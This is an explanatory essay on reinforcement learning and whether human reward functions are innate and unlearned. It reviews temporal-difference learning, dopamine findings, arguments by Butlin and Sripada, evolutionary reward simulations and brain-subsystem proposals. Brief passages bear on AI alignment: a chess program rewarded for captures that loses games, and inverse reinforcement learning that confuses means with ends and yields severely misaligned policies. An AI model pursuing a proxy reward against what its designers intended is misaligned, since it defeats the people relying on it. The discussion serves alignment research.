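# Human reward functions as innate, unlearned dispositions: the case for and against

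## Reward, learned value and reinforcers

In the theory of reinforcement learning, a reward function is the rule that assigns a number to what happens to an agent at each step, and the agent uses those numbers to learn what to do. Computer scientists developed the theory to build machines that learn by trial and error, and they took many of its ideas from the psychology of animal learning. Psychologists and neuroscientists have since used it to model animals and people. Engineers give machines their reward functions, but anyone who applies the theory to people has to explain what serves as the reward function in a person and how it came to be there.

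### States, actions, returns and values

The theory divides time into steps. At step t, the agent is in a state, sₜ, which represents the information it has about its situation, and it picks an action, aₜ, from those available in that state. It then enters a new state, sₜ₊₁, and receives a reward, rₜ₊₁. For a mouse in a maze, standing at a fork is a state, turning left is an action, and standing in the left-hand arm is the next state.

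The reward function fixes the size of the reward:

r = R(s, a, s′)

Here s′ is the state that follows s. In simpler versions the reward depends on the state alone. The reward can be positive, negative or zero, and in many problems it is zero nearly all the time. For example, a chess program might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the game ends.

A good agent looks beyond the next reward to the whole stream of rewards to come. The discounted return adds up that stream:

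Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 on the next step adds 1 to the return, and the same reward two steps later adds 0.81. If γ is 0, only the next reward matters.

The value function gives the return that the agent can expect, on average, from each state:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

E stands for the expected value, which depends on the agent's policy, its way of choosing actions. Reward and value often differ. In *Reinforcement learning*, the philosopher Haas gives the example of making coffee. Drinking the coffee may be rewarding and grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but grinding has a high value because it leads to the drink.

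### A sound and a piece of cheese

An agent new to its world has to estimate these values. Temporal-difference learning corrects each estimate using the next one, which is quicker than waiting for the final outcome. Haas explains the idea with weather forecasts. Suppose Monday's forecast gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday, and Tuesday's gives 60%. A temporal-difference learner lowers Monday's estimate on Tuesday, without waiting for Saturday.

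The method rests on a simple fact about returns: the return from here equals the next reward plus the discounted return from the next state. An estimate V(s) should therefore match r + γV(s′), and when it does not, the agent moves it part of the way:

V(s) becomes V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The expression in square brackets is the prediction error, usually written δ (delta). It is positive when the outcome is better than the agent expected and negative when it is worse. The learning rate α (alpha) sets how much of the error the agent corrects in each update.

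*Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) illustrates the rule with a mouse that hears a sound and then receives cheese. Let the reward for the cheese be 1, α be 0.1 and γ be 1. Each trial ends with the cheese, so no further reward follows and V(s′) is 0. The mouse starts with no expectations, so the value of the sound begins at 0. On the first trial, the prediction error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the value of the sound rises by a tenth of that, to 0.1. On the second trial, the sound already has a value of 0.1, so the error is 0.9 and the value rises to 0.19.

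| Trial | Reward for cheese | Value of sound before | Prediction error | Value of sound after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.271 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.613 | 0.387 | 0.651 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.865 | 0.135 | 0.878 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.994 | 0.006 | 0.995 |

After n trials the value of the sound is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which approaches 1. The mouse now treats the sound very differently than it did at first, but its reward function has not changed. Cheese gives a reward of 1 on both the first trial and the fiftieth. If the experimenter withholds the cheese on the next trial, the error is 0 − 0.995, and the value of the sound drops to about 0.895.

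Value can also spread backwards. Suppose a light now comes on before the sound. No cheese arrives when the sound replaces the light, so r is 0, but the sound already has a value near 1. The error is therefore close to 1, and the light starts to gain value from the sound.

### Primary and conditioned reinforcers

Psychologists had names for stimuli like the cheese and the sound long before anyone wrote down the rule. A primary reinforcer is a stimulus that produces a reward signal without earlier pairing with another reward. De Font-Reaulx lists high-calorie food, sexual activity and bodily harm as the standard cases, with bodily harm producing negative reward. A conditioned, or secondary, reinforcer is a once neutral stimulus that animals will work for after it has repeatedly come before a reward. The sound and a $20 bill are both conditioned reinforcers.

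The prediction error explains how a conditioned reinforcer can strengthen a behaviour. If pressing a lever turns on the sound, the mouse moves from a low-value state to a high-value one. The error is positive even though r is zero, so the mouse becomes more likely to press again. The computer scientist Barto (2012) writes in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* that an increase in the predicted return "acts as a reward itself". Behaviour is therefore a poor guide to the reward function, because an animal may work hard for something that is in its reward function, or only because it has learned what that thing leads to.

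One way to tell a conditioned reinforcer from a primary one is to stop pairing it with the primary reward it predicts. Barto notes that a conditioned reinforcer loses its power unless this pairing is often repeated. Barto uses this to argue that the primary reinforcers include more than food, drink and sex, because the chance to explore keeps motivating animals without such pairing, and children explore so soon after birth that they have had little time to learn that exploring leads to other rewards.

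### Learning with and without a model

The mouse in the table is a model-free learner, which stores a single number for the sound and no record of why the number is high. This takes little computation, but the number changes only when the mouse goes through the experience again. A model-based learner also stores what leads to what and how much reward to expect at each point, and it works out values by looking ahead. If it discovers that the cheese has gone bad, it can lower the sound's value at once.

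Animals appear to do both. In 1981 Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then removed the lever, let the rats eat pellets freely, and gave some of them injections that caused nausea until those rats refused the pellets, a procedure called devaluation. When the lever came back, now disconnected from the pellet dispenser, the injected rats pressed it less than the others from the start, although pressing had never made them ill. They seem to have combined two facts, that the lever brings pellets and that pellets are now bad. A year later, Adams found that devaluation had little effect on rats with much longer training (500 rewarded presses instead of 100). Those rats pressed out of habit, as a model-free learner would.

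A model affects how quickly values adjust when reward changes, but a planner still needs reward to determine which of its predicted outcomes are good.

### Dopamine and the prediction error

Behaviour alone gives some reason to think that animals learn from prediction errors. If a light reliably comes before food, a rat learns to expect food when it sees the light. If the experimenter then adds a sound to the light and the same food follows, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound, an effect psychologists call blocking. The rat already fully expects the food because of the light, so there is no error to learn from.

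Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared the temporal-difference rule with recordings from single neurons in alert monkeys and found what looked like the rule's prediction error in the brain. The neurons lie in the midbrain and release dopamine, a chemical messenger, in areas involved in motivation and goal-directed behaviour. In one task, a monkey received a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on.

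Early in training, most of the dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing dropped well below its usual rate at exactly the time the juice should have come. That was more than a second after the light, and nothing in between signaled the moment.

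The prediction error in the mouse example follows the same pattern. It is 1 at the cheese on the first trial, near 0 at the cheese once the mouse has learned, and near −1 if the cheese then fails to arrive. A sound that begins at an unpredictable moment produces a positive error, like the burst at the light, because it takes the trained mouse from a state with little value to one with a value near 1. Schultz and colleagues trained a computer model on a similar task, with the reward 20 time steps after the cue, and its error signal followed the same course as the neurons' firing.

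The fit was good but not perfect. Between 55% and 80% of the neurons showed these responses, and they also fired at new stimuli for the first few presentations. Researchers still dispute what else dopamine signals. The more important limit here is that the model needs a measure of reward, r, as an input. Schultz and colleagues assumed that this measure reaches the dopamine neurons from elsewhere in the brain. Training changes V but not r. The 1997 result is therefore good evidence about how animals correct their learned values, but very little evidence about where the rewards come from.

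### The two jobs of reward

Reward appears in two places in the formulas above, with a different role in each. In the return, it defines success, which in the theory is the extent to which an agent collects reward over time. In the temporal-difference rule, it provides the feedback the agent learns from. De Font-Reaulx treats these roles as two requirements for anything proposed as reward in people. It has to provide the signals that update values, and it has to be what the agent is trying to achieve.

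In a machine, the same number serves as both the teaching signal and the goal, because an engineer arranged it that way. This can go wrong. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game, while still doing well by its own reward function. Nobody arranged this in people, and it is an open question whether one thing serves both purposes in them. The taste of sugar is a plausible teaching signal because it is simple, quick and present from early on, but it is a much less plausible account of what someone is after in scientific work or in love.

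### Where the agent ends

The usual diagram of reinforcement learning has an arrow carrying reward from the environment to the agent. This is harmless for a program that plays a video game, because the game supplies the points. But a mouse's environment doesn't supply points. Cheese has a smell, a taste and some calories, but the "1" in the table isn't one of its properties.

Barto deals with this by defining the agent more narrowly, as only the component of an animal that handles reward-based learning. Everything else is the agent's environment. The external environment is the world outside the animal. The internal environment is the rest of the animal, including much of its brain, and it contains the "critic", which turns states into reward signals. Every reward signal therefore arises inside the organism, though a pat on the head, drinking water when thirsty or recalling a memory can trigger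 one. Barto, Singh and Lewis make the same point about food in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, where the signal depends on how full the animal is as well as on what it eats.

The redrawn diagram leaves open whether rewards are innate. By convention, whatever the agent cannot change at will belongs to its environment, so the learning component cannot change the reward value of cheese at will. But another learning process in the same brain might slowly alter the critic. Barto and colleagues do hold that evolution has hard-wired the primary rewards of animals, but that is a biological claim and needs biological evidence. The standard mathematical theory cannot provide this evidence because, as Barto says, it takes the reward signal as given and does not explain the processes that generate it.

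The philosopher Patrick Butlin proposed in 2021 that a person's reward function, the rule that computes reward signals, is an innate, unlearned disposition to treat stimuli as good or bad for the purpose of learning. Others hold that people also acquire new rewards as they learn, or that nothing in a person plays the whole role that the theory gives to a reward function.

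## The case for an innate reward function

One prominent approach to AI safety is to build AI systems that learn what people value and then promote it. But people value things in several ways, and a system that learned one of these might behave quite differently from a system that learned another. In *AI alignment and human reward*, Butlin (2021) asked whether the human reward function would be a good choice for such systems to learn, which first required defining it.

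In the poster *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin sorts the ways of valuing into four groups. An example from *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) helps to tell them apart. Miriam gets a flu vaccination because she does not want to catch flu.

| Way of valuing | Butlin's examples | Miriam's case |
|---|---|---|
| Choices or dispositions to choose | Preferences, understood as dispositions to choose | She goes to the clinic |
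| Evaluative attitudes | Desires, intentions, beliefs about what is good | She wants protection and thinks the vaccine worth having |
| Evaluative representations that need not be conscious | The values of actions and outcomes in reinforcement learning | Her brain's estimate of how well a clinic visit turns out |
| Dispositions to treat stimuli as valuable in cognition | Dispositions to take pleasure, reward functions | Fever and a sore arm count as bad when she learns from them |

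### Butlin's definition

Butlin puts reward functions in the last group. A person's reward function describes their "innate disposition to treat stimuli as having values for the purpose of value learning".

A disposition is a fact about what would happen under certain conditions. Glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and a baby who has never been hurt can already have a reward function that assigns injury a negative value. Butlin needs such a disposition because people do not perceive reward itself and have to generate a reward signal from sights, tastes and pains. The reward function describes how a person would turn any stimulus into that signal, and the brain need not store it as a list.

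Butlin's definition includes the words "for the purpose of value learning" because people can evaluate the same thing differently when they choose, judge and learn. Miriam judges the injection to be good, but the pain of the needle, taken alone, would lead her to learn to avoid clinics. Only the pain's effect on learning bears on her reward function. The theory gives reward two roles, but the definition uses only its role in learning, so someone can accept the definition without believing that people aim at reward.

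Butlin adds "innate" because learned values also influence later learning. The prediction error adds the reward r to the learned value of the next state, V(s′), so both can drive learning. When the mouse came to value the light that preceded the sound, it learned from the sound's value of about 1 just as it would have learned from a reward of 1. The mouse was therefore disposed to treat the sound as good for the purpose of learning, and without the word "innate", the sound would belong to its reward function. A person's reward function would likewise include money, a teacher's praise and everything else the person had learned to value, so it could no longer explain where learned values come from.

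"Innate" here means "not learned", though philosophers have several stricter accounts of the word. Because Butlin defines reward functions as innate, "human reward functions are innate" is true by definition, and no experiment could refute it. Experiments can, however, test whether everything that produces reward signals in people is innate. Learning might make a once neutral outcome produce reward signals in its own right, even after the original rewards have gone. Butlin's definition excludes such an outcome, but Butlin's reason for adding "innate" doesn't cover it, because that reason concerns V(s′) and the outcome would contribute to r.

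### Food and ice cream

Butlin lists food, sex and some social interactions as stimuli with positive values in a normal human reward function, and injury and illness as stimuli with negative values. Ice cream, books, sports and specific friendships are outside the function because people must learn to value them.

Ice cream is food, but the innate disposition presumably responds to something more general, such as sweetness or calories, and a child has to learn that ice cream provides it. Friendship could work the same way. A child may find friendly company rewarding from the start but still have to learn that a particular classmate provides it. Whether something belongs to the reward function therefore depends on how we describe it. A mouthful of ice cream belongs when described as sweet food, while the sight of an ice cream van has only learned value.

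Butlin calls the reward function a person's "most fundamental values", in the sense that the person's other values are learned from it and depend on circumstances. A child who grew up loving baseball might, with the same reward function, have loved cricket in another country. "Fundamental" refers to the origin of these values, not their strength. Hunger strikers, for example, refuse food for a cause. If Butlin is right, they learned to value the cause through past rewards, and it now outweighs food, which was rewarding from the start.

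The reward function may therefore be the wrong place to look for what someone cares about. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes human values as learned concepts that group together situations in which a person has received rewards. On this account, the person comes to value those situations for their own sake, and the feelings attached to the concepts may encode part of the brain's value function. A particular friendship can then be one of a person's values, and the reward function helps explain how it became one.

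### Would a high-reward life be a good life?

Butlin tests any set of values that an AI system might learn and promote by asking whether a life that scored very highly by those values would be good for the person living it. Butlin judges this using a list of goods condensed from the work of the philosopher Guy Fletcher. The list includes pleasure, happiness, aesthetic experience, friendship, virtue, and perfectionist goods such as knowledge, achievement, and excellence in play and work.

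The reward function passes part of the test if people get high levels of social reward only from real friendships and family relationships. A high-reward life would then have plenty of food, good relationships and little physical suffering, and Butlin thinks happiness would presumably follow. The perfectionist goods are the most likely to be missing, because someone could be well fed, loved and healthy but never learn or achieve much.

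Rewards for learning and play might fill this gap. The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan argued in 1985 that people are intrinsically motivated to learn, explore, play and achieve goals, meaning that they do these things without needing a further reward. Butlin cites work by Jürgen Schmidhuber and by Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues that explains part of this by treating progress in learning as rewarding. A learner with such a reward loses interest in puzzles it has mastered and in random noise it can never learn to predict, because neither offers any more progress. If people have this reward innately, a high-reward life would involve gaining knowledge and developing abilities. Butlin adds that other rewards may explain other parts of intrinsic motivation, in which case such a life would also include achievement and excellence.

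This helps only partly, because a reward for progress does not distinguish steady progress at a trivial video game from progress in medicine.

The assumption about friendship is weaker. Butlin's reward function is a disposition to respond to stimuli, and a good enough imitation of a friend might supply the same stimuli as a real one. Many philosophers think that life in Robert Nozick's Experience Machine, an imaginary device that simulates any life its user wants, would not be a good one, and Butlin is wary of any target that would give such a life a high score. Under Barto's narrow definition of the agent, as the component of an animal that learns from reward signals, even direct stimulation of the brain could produce a high-reward life. Butlin also doubts that people have a single reward function, because they seem to use several learning systems. *The case for value as a common currency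 in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026), however, defends the idea of a shared currency against critics.

Butlin's own examples raise another difficulty. If a person's reward function does not include specific friendships, an AI system that promoted their reward would have no reason to protect their current friendships, provided it could supply equally rewarding new ones.

There is also the practical matter of how a system would find out what someone's reward function is. Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring a reward function from behavior, on the assumption that the behavior is a reasonable way of getting reward. De Font-Reaulx argues that, applied to people, it recovers their preferences and misses the reward function that helped to produce them. A simple formula for the value of an outcome o makes the difference clear:

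V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is the value o has in itself, and Impact(o, xᵢ) is the difference o makes to the expected value of a further outcome xᵢ. Suppose Miriam gives catching flu a value of −100 and avoiding it a value of 0, and the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. Her expected loss falls from 10 to 4, so the impact is +6. If the sore arm counts for −1, being vaccinated has a total value of +5. A system that observes her choice may infer that vaccination is rewarding, when its reward is −1. If she later became immune to flu, she would have no reason to get vaccinated again, but a system that had made this inference would keep arranging appointments.

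*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that if people rate situations by their learned value and a standard algorithm takes the ratings as evidence of reward, the algorithm recovers a blend of reward and value. In the paper's worked example, the policy that scores best on this blend is severely misaligned. Even a slight confusion of means with ends can cause such misalignment. A developer who chose reward functions as the target therefore could not simply infer them from people's choices.

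### Why some standard has to come first

Whether or not reward functions make a good target for AI, there is a general argument, based on how learning gets started, that people must have something like one and cannot have learned all of it.

1. An agent that learns what is worth doing needs a standard of success, by which some outcomes count as better than others.
2. The agent cannot learn this standard by the same process, because the process has no other standard for ranking the candidates.
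3. If the agent did learn the standard, it used another process with another standard.
4. This chain cannot go back forever, because the agent has existed for only a limited time.
5. So the agent has at least one standard that it did not learn.

The temporal-difference rule illustrates the first step. If a mouse's rewards are all 0 and its values all start at 0, the prediction error is 0 + 0 − 0 whatever the mouse does, so after a million trials it still values everything equally.

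The philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada develops the first two steps in a 2026 talk, *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*. Sripada points out that learning algorithms in general have two parts. An objective function defines success, and learning adjusts the model's parameters to improve performance by that measure. In reinforcement learning, the objective function is the reward function, so a designer or "biology" has to specify it in advance.

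Sripada mainly asks whether such an agent can deserve blame. An agent with a reward of 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes may end up with grapes by accident, or because it is wrong about where the cheese is. But if its values are accurate and it makes no mistakes, it will always choose the cheese over the grapes, and experience will never teach it to prefer grapes. Sripada concludes that an agent whose reward function favors bad deeds over good ones in the same way is not truly responsible for the bad things it does.

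Sripada thinks it plausible that people are agents of this sort, but treats the question as empirical and open. Sripada makes the positive case in *The Valuationist Model of Human Agent Architecture* (2025), which de Font-Reaulx cites for the view that minds contain simple, non-conceptual representations of expected value that steer behavior. Someone who rejects that view can accept everything in the talk about cheese and grapes and still deny that it applies to people.

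In the talk, Sripada calls the reward function "immutable", meaning only that value learning cannot modify it. A brain injury or the hormones of puberty might still change it.

### Higher-order rewards and Bayesian priors

One objection is that an agent could learn its reward function if it had a second, higher-order one. For example, it might try out a reward for fishing and a reward for farming, and keep whichever leaves it better fed over the year. Sripada replies that the higher-order function is then fixed. The agent did not learn to prefer being well fed, and that preference limits which lower-order rewards it can knowingly choose. This is a good defense of an unlearned standard, but an agent that keeps the farming reward has still learned to find farming rewarding.

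Another proposal gives the agent a purely formal aim, such as doing whatever morality requires. The agent might begin by thinking it fine to deceive others for its own benefit, ask whether it could rationally will that as a universal law, and change its mind. Sripada responds with a second agent, whose formal aim is to do whatever its selfish interests require. This agent can reach the same moral principle by the same reasoning, but the principle will not motivate it. Whether the principle motivates an agent therefore still depends on the aim the agent starts with. But the first agent also shows that an innate standard could have very little content, because nearly all of that agent's specific goals come from its later reasoning.

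Perhaps a person's first reward function matters little in the long run, like a Bayesian learner's prior credences, or degrees of belief. A Bayesian learner revises these credences as evidence arrives. Two learners who start far apart will end up agreeing if they see enough evidence, as long as neither starts with a credence of exactly 0 or 1.

Sripada thinks this pairs up the wrong things. Credences change with learning, so they correspond to learned values. The reward function corresponds to the measure of accuracy that makes some credences count as better than others. One such measure, the Brier score, is the squared distance between a credence and the truth. If it rains, a forecaster who gave rain a 70% chance gets a penalty of 0.09, and one who gave it 20% gets 0.64. Both forecasters may change their credences in response to evidence about the weather, but neither learns from that evidence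 that a larger penalty is better.

The mouse example illustrates this with numbers. If the sound starts with a value of 0, fifty trials with cheese bring it to 0.995, and if it starts at 5, they bring it to 1.02, so the starting value hardly matters. But if cheese gave a reward of −1, the value would approach −1 from either start, and further trials would only bring it closer. Sripada's reply seems right. Even de Font-Reaulx, who compares reward signals to evidence and denies that people aim at them, assumes that the signals are innate and that the aim itself never changes.

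### How a football team becomes rewarding

Nobody is born a fan of the Detroit Lions, an American football team. Sripada uses this example to explain how a fixed starting point could lead to such local passions, through a process called reward attachment. A child watches the Lions with their father and friends. The child is innately disposed to find camaraderie and displays of athleticism rewarding, and these form the "attachment basis". The attachment process ties them to the team, which becomes a "reward object". The team is then itself a source of reward signals, from which the fan can learn to value other things, such as a season ticket.

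Sripada suggests latent variable learning as a first account of the process. In this kind of learning, the learner infers a hidden factor behind things that tend to occur together. In this case, the hidden factor is presumably the Lions, which all those good afternoons had in common.

Sripada therefore uses "prespecified reward function" as shorthand for a prespecified attachment basis. Sripada's and Butlin's positions are both versions of the innate view, but Butlin places sports outside the reward function, so a Lions victory would have learned value, like the sound that predicts cheese. Sripada treats the team as a source of reward. The two positions could lead to different expectations if the father died and the friends lost interest. A value that rested on the prospect of company should fade once the company stopped, but an attachment could survive, and many people do keep following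 a parent's team alone.

Attachment also makes it harder to call the reward function "immutable". Before the child became a fan, a Lions victory produced no reward, and afterwards it did. If the reward function is the rule that assigns numbers to what happens, that rule has changed. Sripada can say that a deeper rule, which takes the person's history as an input, has stayed the same. But anyone could describe any learner as following one fixed rule from histories to responses, even a learner who picks up entirely new rewards. The claim that the basis is innate therefore explains very little unless the basis limits what people can become attached to.

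### What the argument proves

The starting-point argument proves that an agent which learns what is worth doing has at least one standard it did not learn. The claim that all rewards are innate needs a further premise, that learning can never create a new standard, and none of the five steps supports it. Similarly, the first compiler (a program that translates other programs into machine code) had to be written without a compiler, but programmers normally use an existing compiler to build the next one.

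De Font-Reaulx uses the regress against the view that reward in people is the achievement of goals they have acquired. Acquiring a new ultimate goal looks like learning, and learning requires a target, which is what the goal was supposed to provide. This is a serious problem for the view that all human rewards are acquired, but not for the view that innate rewards come first and people acquire others later.

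This regress is easily confused with an older one about reasons. In a passage that de Font-Reaulx quotes, David Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man answers that he wants to stay healthy, because sickness is painful, but he can give no further reason for hating pain. Hume's chain consists of reasons that a person has now, and it ends in something the person wants for its own sake, which need not be innate. A Lions fan, for example, may have no further reason for wanting the team to win, but was not born wanting it.

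The argument also leaves open how many innate standards there are and how long they matter. One might get learning started in infancy but have little influence by age thirty. The argument's second step applies most clearly to learning that uses reward as its standard. Latent variable learning looks for patterns, and its standard is how well they account for what the learner observes. Such learning might create a new source of reward without first evaluating it as worthwhile. It would still rely on an unlearned standard, but that standard would be accuracy rather than something like food, sex or injury.

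In *The Evaluative Mind*, Haas (2023) describes two possible sources of reward in people: evolved mechanisms for basics such as food and water, and goals people set for themselves, such as getting married. Haas treats them as complementary and takes no position on how the brain assigns rewards. The starting-point argument is compatible with this combination because it excludes only the possibility that people learned every standard they have.

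## How evolution and the brain could supply innate rewards

If people have an unlearned standard of success, the obvious source is natural selection. Selection could have supplied it only if some reward functions lead to more offspring than others and genes can build a brain that computes the successful ones.

### Evolution as a search for rewards

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, model evolution as a search through possible reward functions. An animal cannot learn from its total number of offspring, because the final count comes too late to be of any use. It needs signals along the way, and some signals teach better than others. The best reward function is the one whose owner, by learning from it, ends up with the highest fitness on average:

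R_best = argmax over R in 𝓡 of E[F(h)], where e ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(R), e⟩

Here 𝓡 is the set of candidate reward functions. To score a candidate R, the modeler gives it to a learner A and places the learner for one lifetime in an environment e drawn at random from a distribution P. The history h records everything that happens to the learner, and F assigns that history a fitness score. The modeler repeats this over many lifetimes and selects the candidate with the highest average fitness.

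The model puts one search inside another. The outer search runs across many lives, so it favors rewards that suit what all the environments have in common, such as the need for food. Within each life, the learner searches for behavior that works in its own environment, such as going where the food is. The learner inherits its rewards and learns its values, much as Butlin proposes for people, but this is an assumption of the model, not a result.

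The candidates always include some "fitness-based" reward functions, which give one number when fitness goes up and a lower number otherwise. The best candidate therefore does at least as well as these, and the simulations test whether it does better.

### A hungry and thirsty learner

In one simulation, walls divide a grid of 36 squares into four connected rooms. One corner always has food and another always has water. These corners vary between environments but stay the same throughout the learner's life of 75,000 steps. At each step the learner can eat, drink, or try to move north, south, east or west.

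Eating ends the learner's hunger for one step. Drinking ends its thirst, which then has a 10% chance of returning at each later step. The learner cannot eat while it is thirsty. Fitness rises by one for every step on which the learner is not hungry, and drinking does not raise it directly.

The learner uses Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning that stores a value for each action in each state. Its state consists of its position and whether it is hungry or thirsty. The reward depends only on hunger and thirst, so each candidate reward function is just four numbers between −1 and 1. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 of them. This one did best:

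| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The learner spends nearly all its time hungry, so the top row matters most. In that row, the reward is 0.04 lower per step when the learner is thirsty, although the fitness measure does not include thirst. Every candidate that beat the best fitness-based function had a penalty of this kind, and 0.04 was about the ideal size. With a much larger penalty, the learner stayed hydrated but did not eat often enough.

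The penalty probably helps because the learner gets the benefit of drinking sooner. Under a fitness-based reward, drinking leads to reward only after the learner has walked back to the food and eaten. Value then has to spread backwards along the whole route, one step at a time. With a thirst penalty, the learner's reward improves as soon as it drinks.

Even among the fitness-based functions, the exact numbers mattered. Functions that gave hunger a small negative reward did better than those that gave it 0, which did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suggest that this is because the learner's values start near 0. If hunger brings a small negative reward, the actions the learner has tried soon have lower values than those it hasn't, so it explores. How good a reward function is therefore depends on the learner as well as the world.

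### Why the best reward differs from fitness

A simple fitness-based reward would be enough for a learner with a good enough learning method and unlimited time in an unchanging world. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) cites a similar argument by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels that someone who fully understood how the world works would do best, in evolutionary terms, by trying to have as many descendants as possible. Real animals have short lives and limited understanding, and a reward for eating or sex can partly make up for this.

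In a second simulation from the 2010 paper, a bird looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. Whenever it eats a worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors, where the bird can't see it without going there. The bird plans ahead using a learned model that considers only what the bird can currently observe, so the model predicts worms where the bird found them before.

| Reward function | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
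|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None (the bird moves at random) | 60.5 |
| Best found: weight 0.147 on eating, 0.989 on actions not taken recently | 408.7 |

A bird rewarded only for worms got stuck and did far worse than one that wandered. The best reward function put most of its weight on novelty, which kept the bird checking every corridor.

In a third simulation, food came in closed boxes, but all the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 of the learner's 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalized hunger slightly less when a box was half open (−0.01 instead of −0.05). The learner spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes, so it was ready when the food arrived. A high starting value for box-opening could not have kept it opening boxes, because learning would have reduced that value while the boxes were empty.

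An innate reward function can therefore cover much more than bodily needs, and can reward exploration and play just as it rewards food. Singh and colleagues go further and argue that sex and childhood play differ only in degree, because both are only predictors of reproductive success, though sex is the more direct one. This makes an innate reward for learning, which Butlin considers, more plausible.

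But the simulations compare fixed reward functions only with other fixed ones. None of the learners could acquire a new reward, so the simulations are no evidence that evolution would favor fixed rewards over flexible ones. The experimenters also chose what the rewards could depend on. They gave the reward function direct access to whether the learner was thirsty or a box was half open, whereas a brain has to work such things out.

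### A learning subsystem and a steering subsystem

In the series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who trained as a physicist, proposes which parts of the brain do this. He divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Byrnes holds that these areas learn from scratch, meaning that genes specify their general layout and learning rules, but their output is useless to a newborn and improves only with experience.

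The steering subsystem is the rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Byrnes thinks genes specify its circuits in detail. These circuits run reflexes such as vomiting and shivering, and send the learning subsystem rewards that make pain bad and eating when hungry good. Byrnes compares them to "business logic", the part of a tax program that contains the tax rules, which are specific and somewhat arbitrary, so a programmer has to write in each one.

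The dopamine experiments don't show where the measure of reward that reaches the dopamine neurons comes from. On this account, it would come from the steering subsystem, which in Barto's terms contains the critic.

On this view, each subsystem needs its own access to the senses. The visual cortex gradually learns to recognize whatever the person often sees. The superior colliculus, in the brainstem, probably picks out a few simple patterns of shape and movement, such as the scuttling of a spider. The colliculus makes mistakes that the cortex would not, but genes can connect it to a reaction before the animal has seen anything.

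### The evidence from cell atlases

If genes specify one part of the brain in much more detail than the other, the difference might show in the cells. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a preprint, argues that it does, drawing on recent atlases of the whole mouse brain. To make these atlases, researchers measured which genes were active in millions of individual cells, sorted the cells into types by their patterns of gene activity, and mapped where each type occurs.

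The atlases contain thousands of types, with most of the diversity below the cortex, in the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum. The cortex, cerebellum, striatum and hippocampus repeat largely the same types from place to place, with modest local variations. Neuroscientists had long expected to find many types in the cortex, and one well-known estimate was as high as 1,000.

The preprint describes the pattern with a power law, K = cNᵇ, where N is the number of neurons in a region, K is the number of cell types, and c and b are constants. The exponent b is below 1 in the learning subsystem and above 1 in the steering subsystem. As a hypothetical example, a region with 100 times as many neurons would have 10 times as many cell types if b were 0.5, and about 250 times as many if b were 1.2.

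The proposed explanation is that a general learning method can reuse the same components, and more copies give it more capacity, as more parameters do in an artificial neural network. Innate reactions cannot share parts as easily. Swallowing, for example, requires a brainstem circuit to activate dozens of muscles in the right order while adjusting to breathing, so that food stays out of the airway. An animal has hundreds of such routines, each with different inputs and outputs.

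This is reasonable evidence that genes specify the deep regions in more detail. It is weaker evidence about reward, because cell types that only control swallowing, breathing or wakefulness add to the brainstem's diversity without computing any reward. The thalamus is also highly diverse, yet the preprint does not include it in the steering subsystem.

The atlases cannot rule out acquired rewards either. If someone learned to find a football team rewarding in itself, the change would presumably be in the strength of connections between cells, not in the cell types, so a brain with many acquired rewards could have the same atlas as a brain with none. The atlases also describe mice, not humans. The preprint lists compassion and curiosity among the innate drives of the steering subsystem, but those two entries do not come from the cell data.

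Stimulation experiments provide more direct evidence. Researchers have produced thirst, air hunger, itch, nausea and a state resembling social isolation in rodents by activating particular groups of cells, which suggests that specific cells can generate specific aversions. In people, electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus has produced despair, shame, extreme generosity and déjà vu, but these results are harder to interpret. Déjà vu is not a reward. Current from an electrode can also affect fibers that connect the stimulated area to the rest of the brain, so a patient's sudden shame does not prove that the hypothalamus computes shame on its own.

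The preprint credits Byrnes with inspiring the idea of the two subsystems and with helping during the writing. This interpretation of the cell data is therefore not independent of Byrnes, although the data are.

### Genes and learned concepts

A well-known objection to counting social rewards as innate is that genes cannot connect a circuit to the concept "friend" the way they can connect one to the eye or the tongue. The nerves from those organs run to much the same places in everyone, but each brain forms the concept "friend" from its own experience, in neurons that no one could predict.

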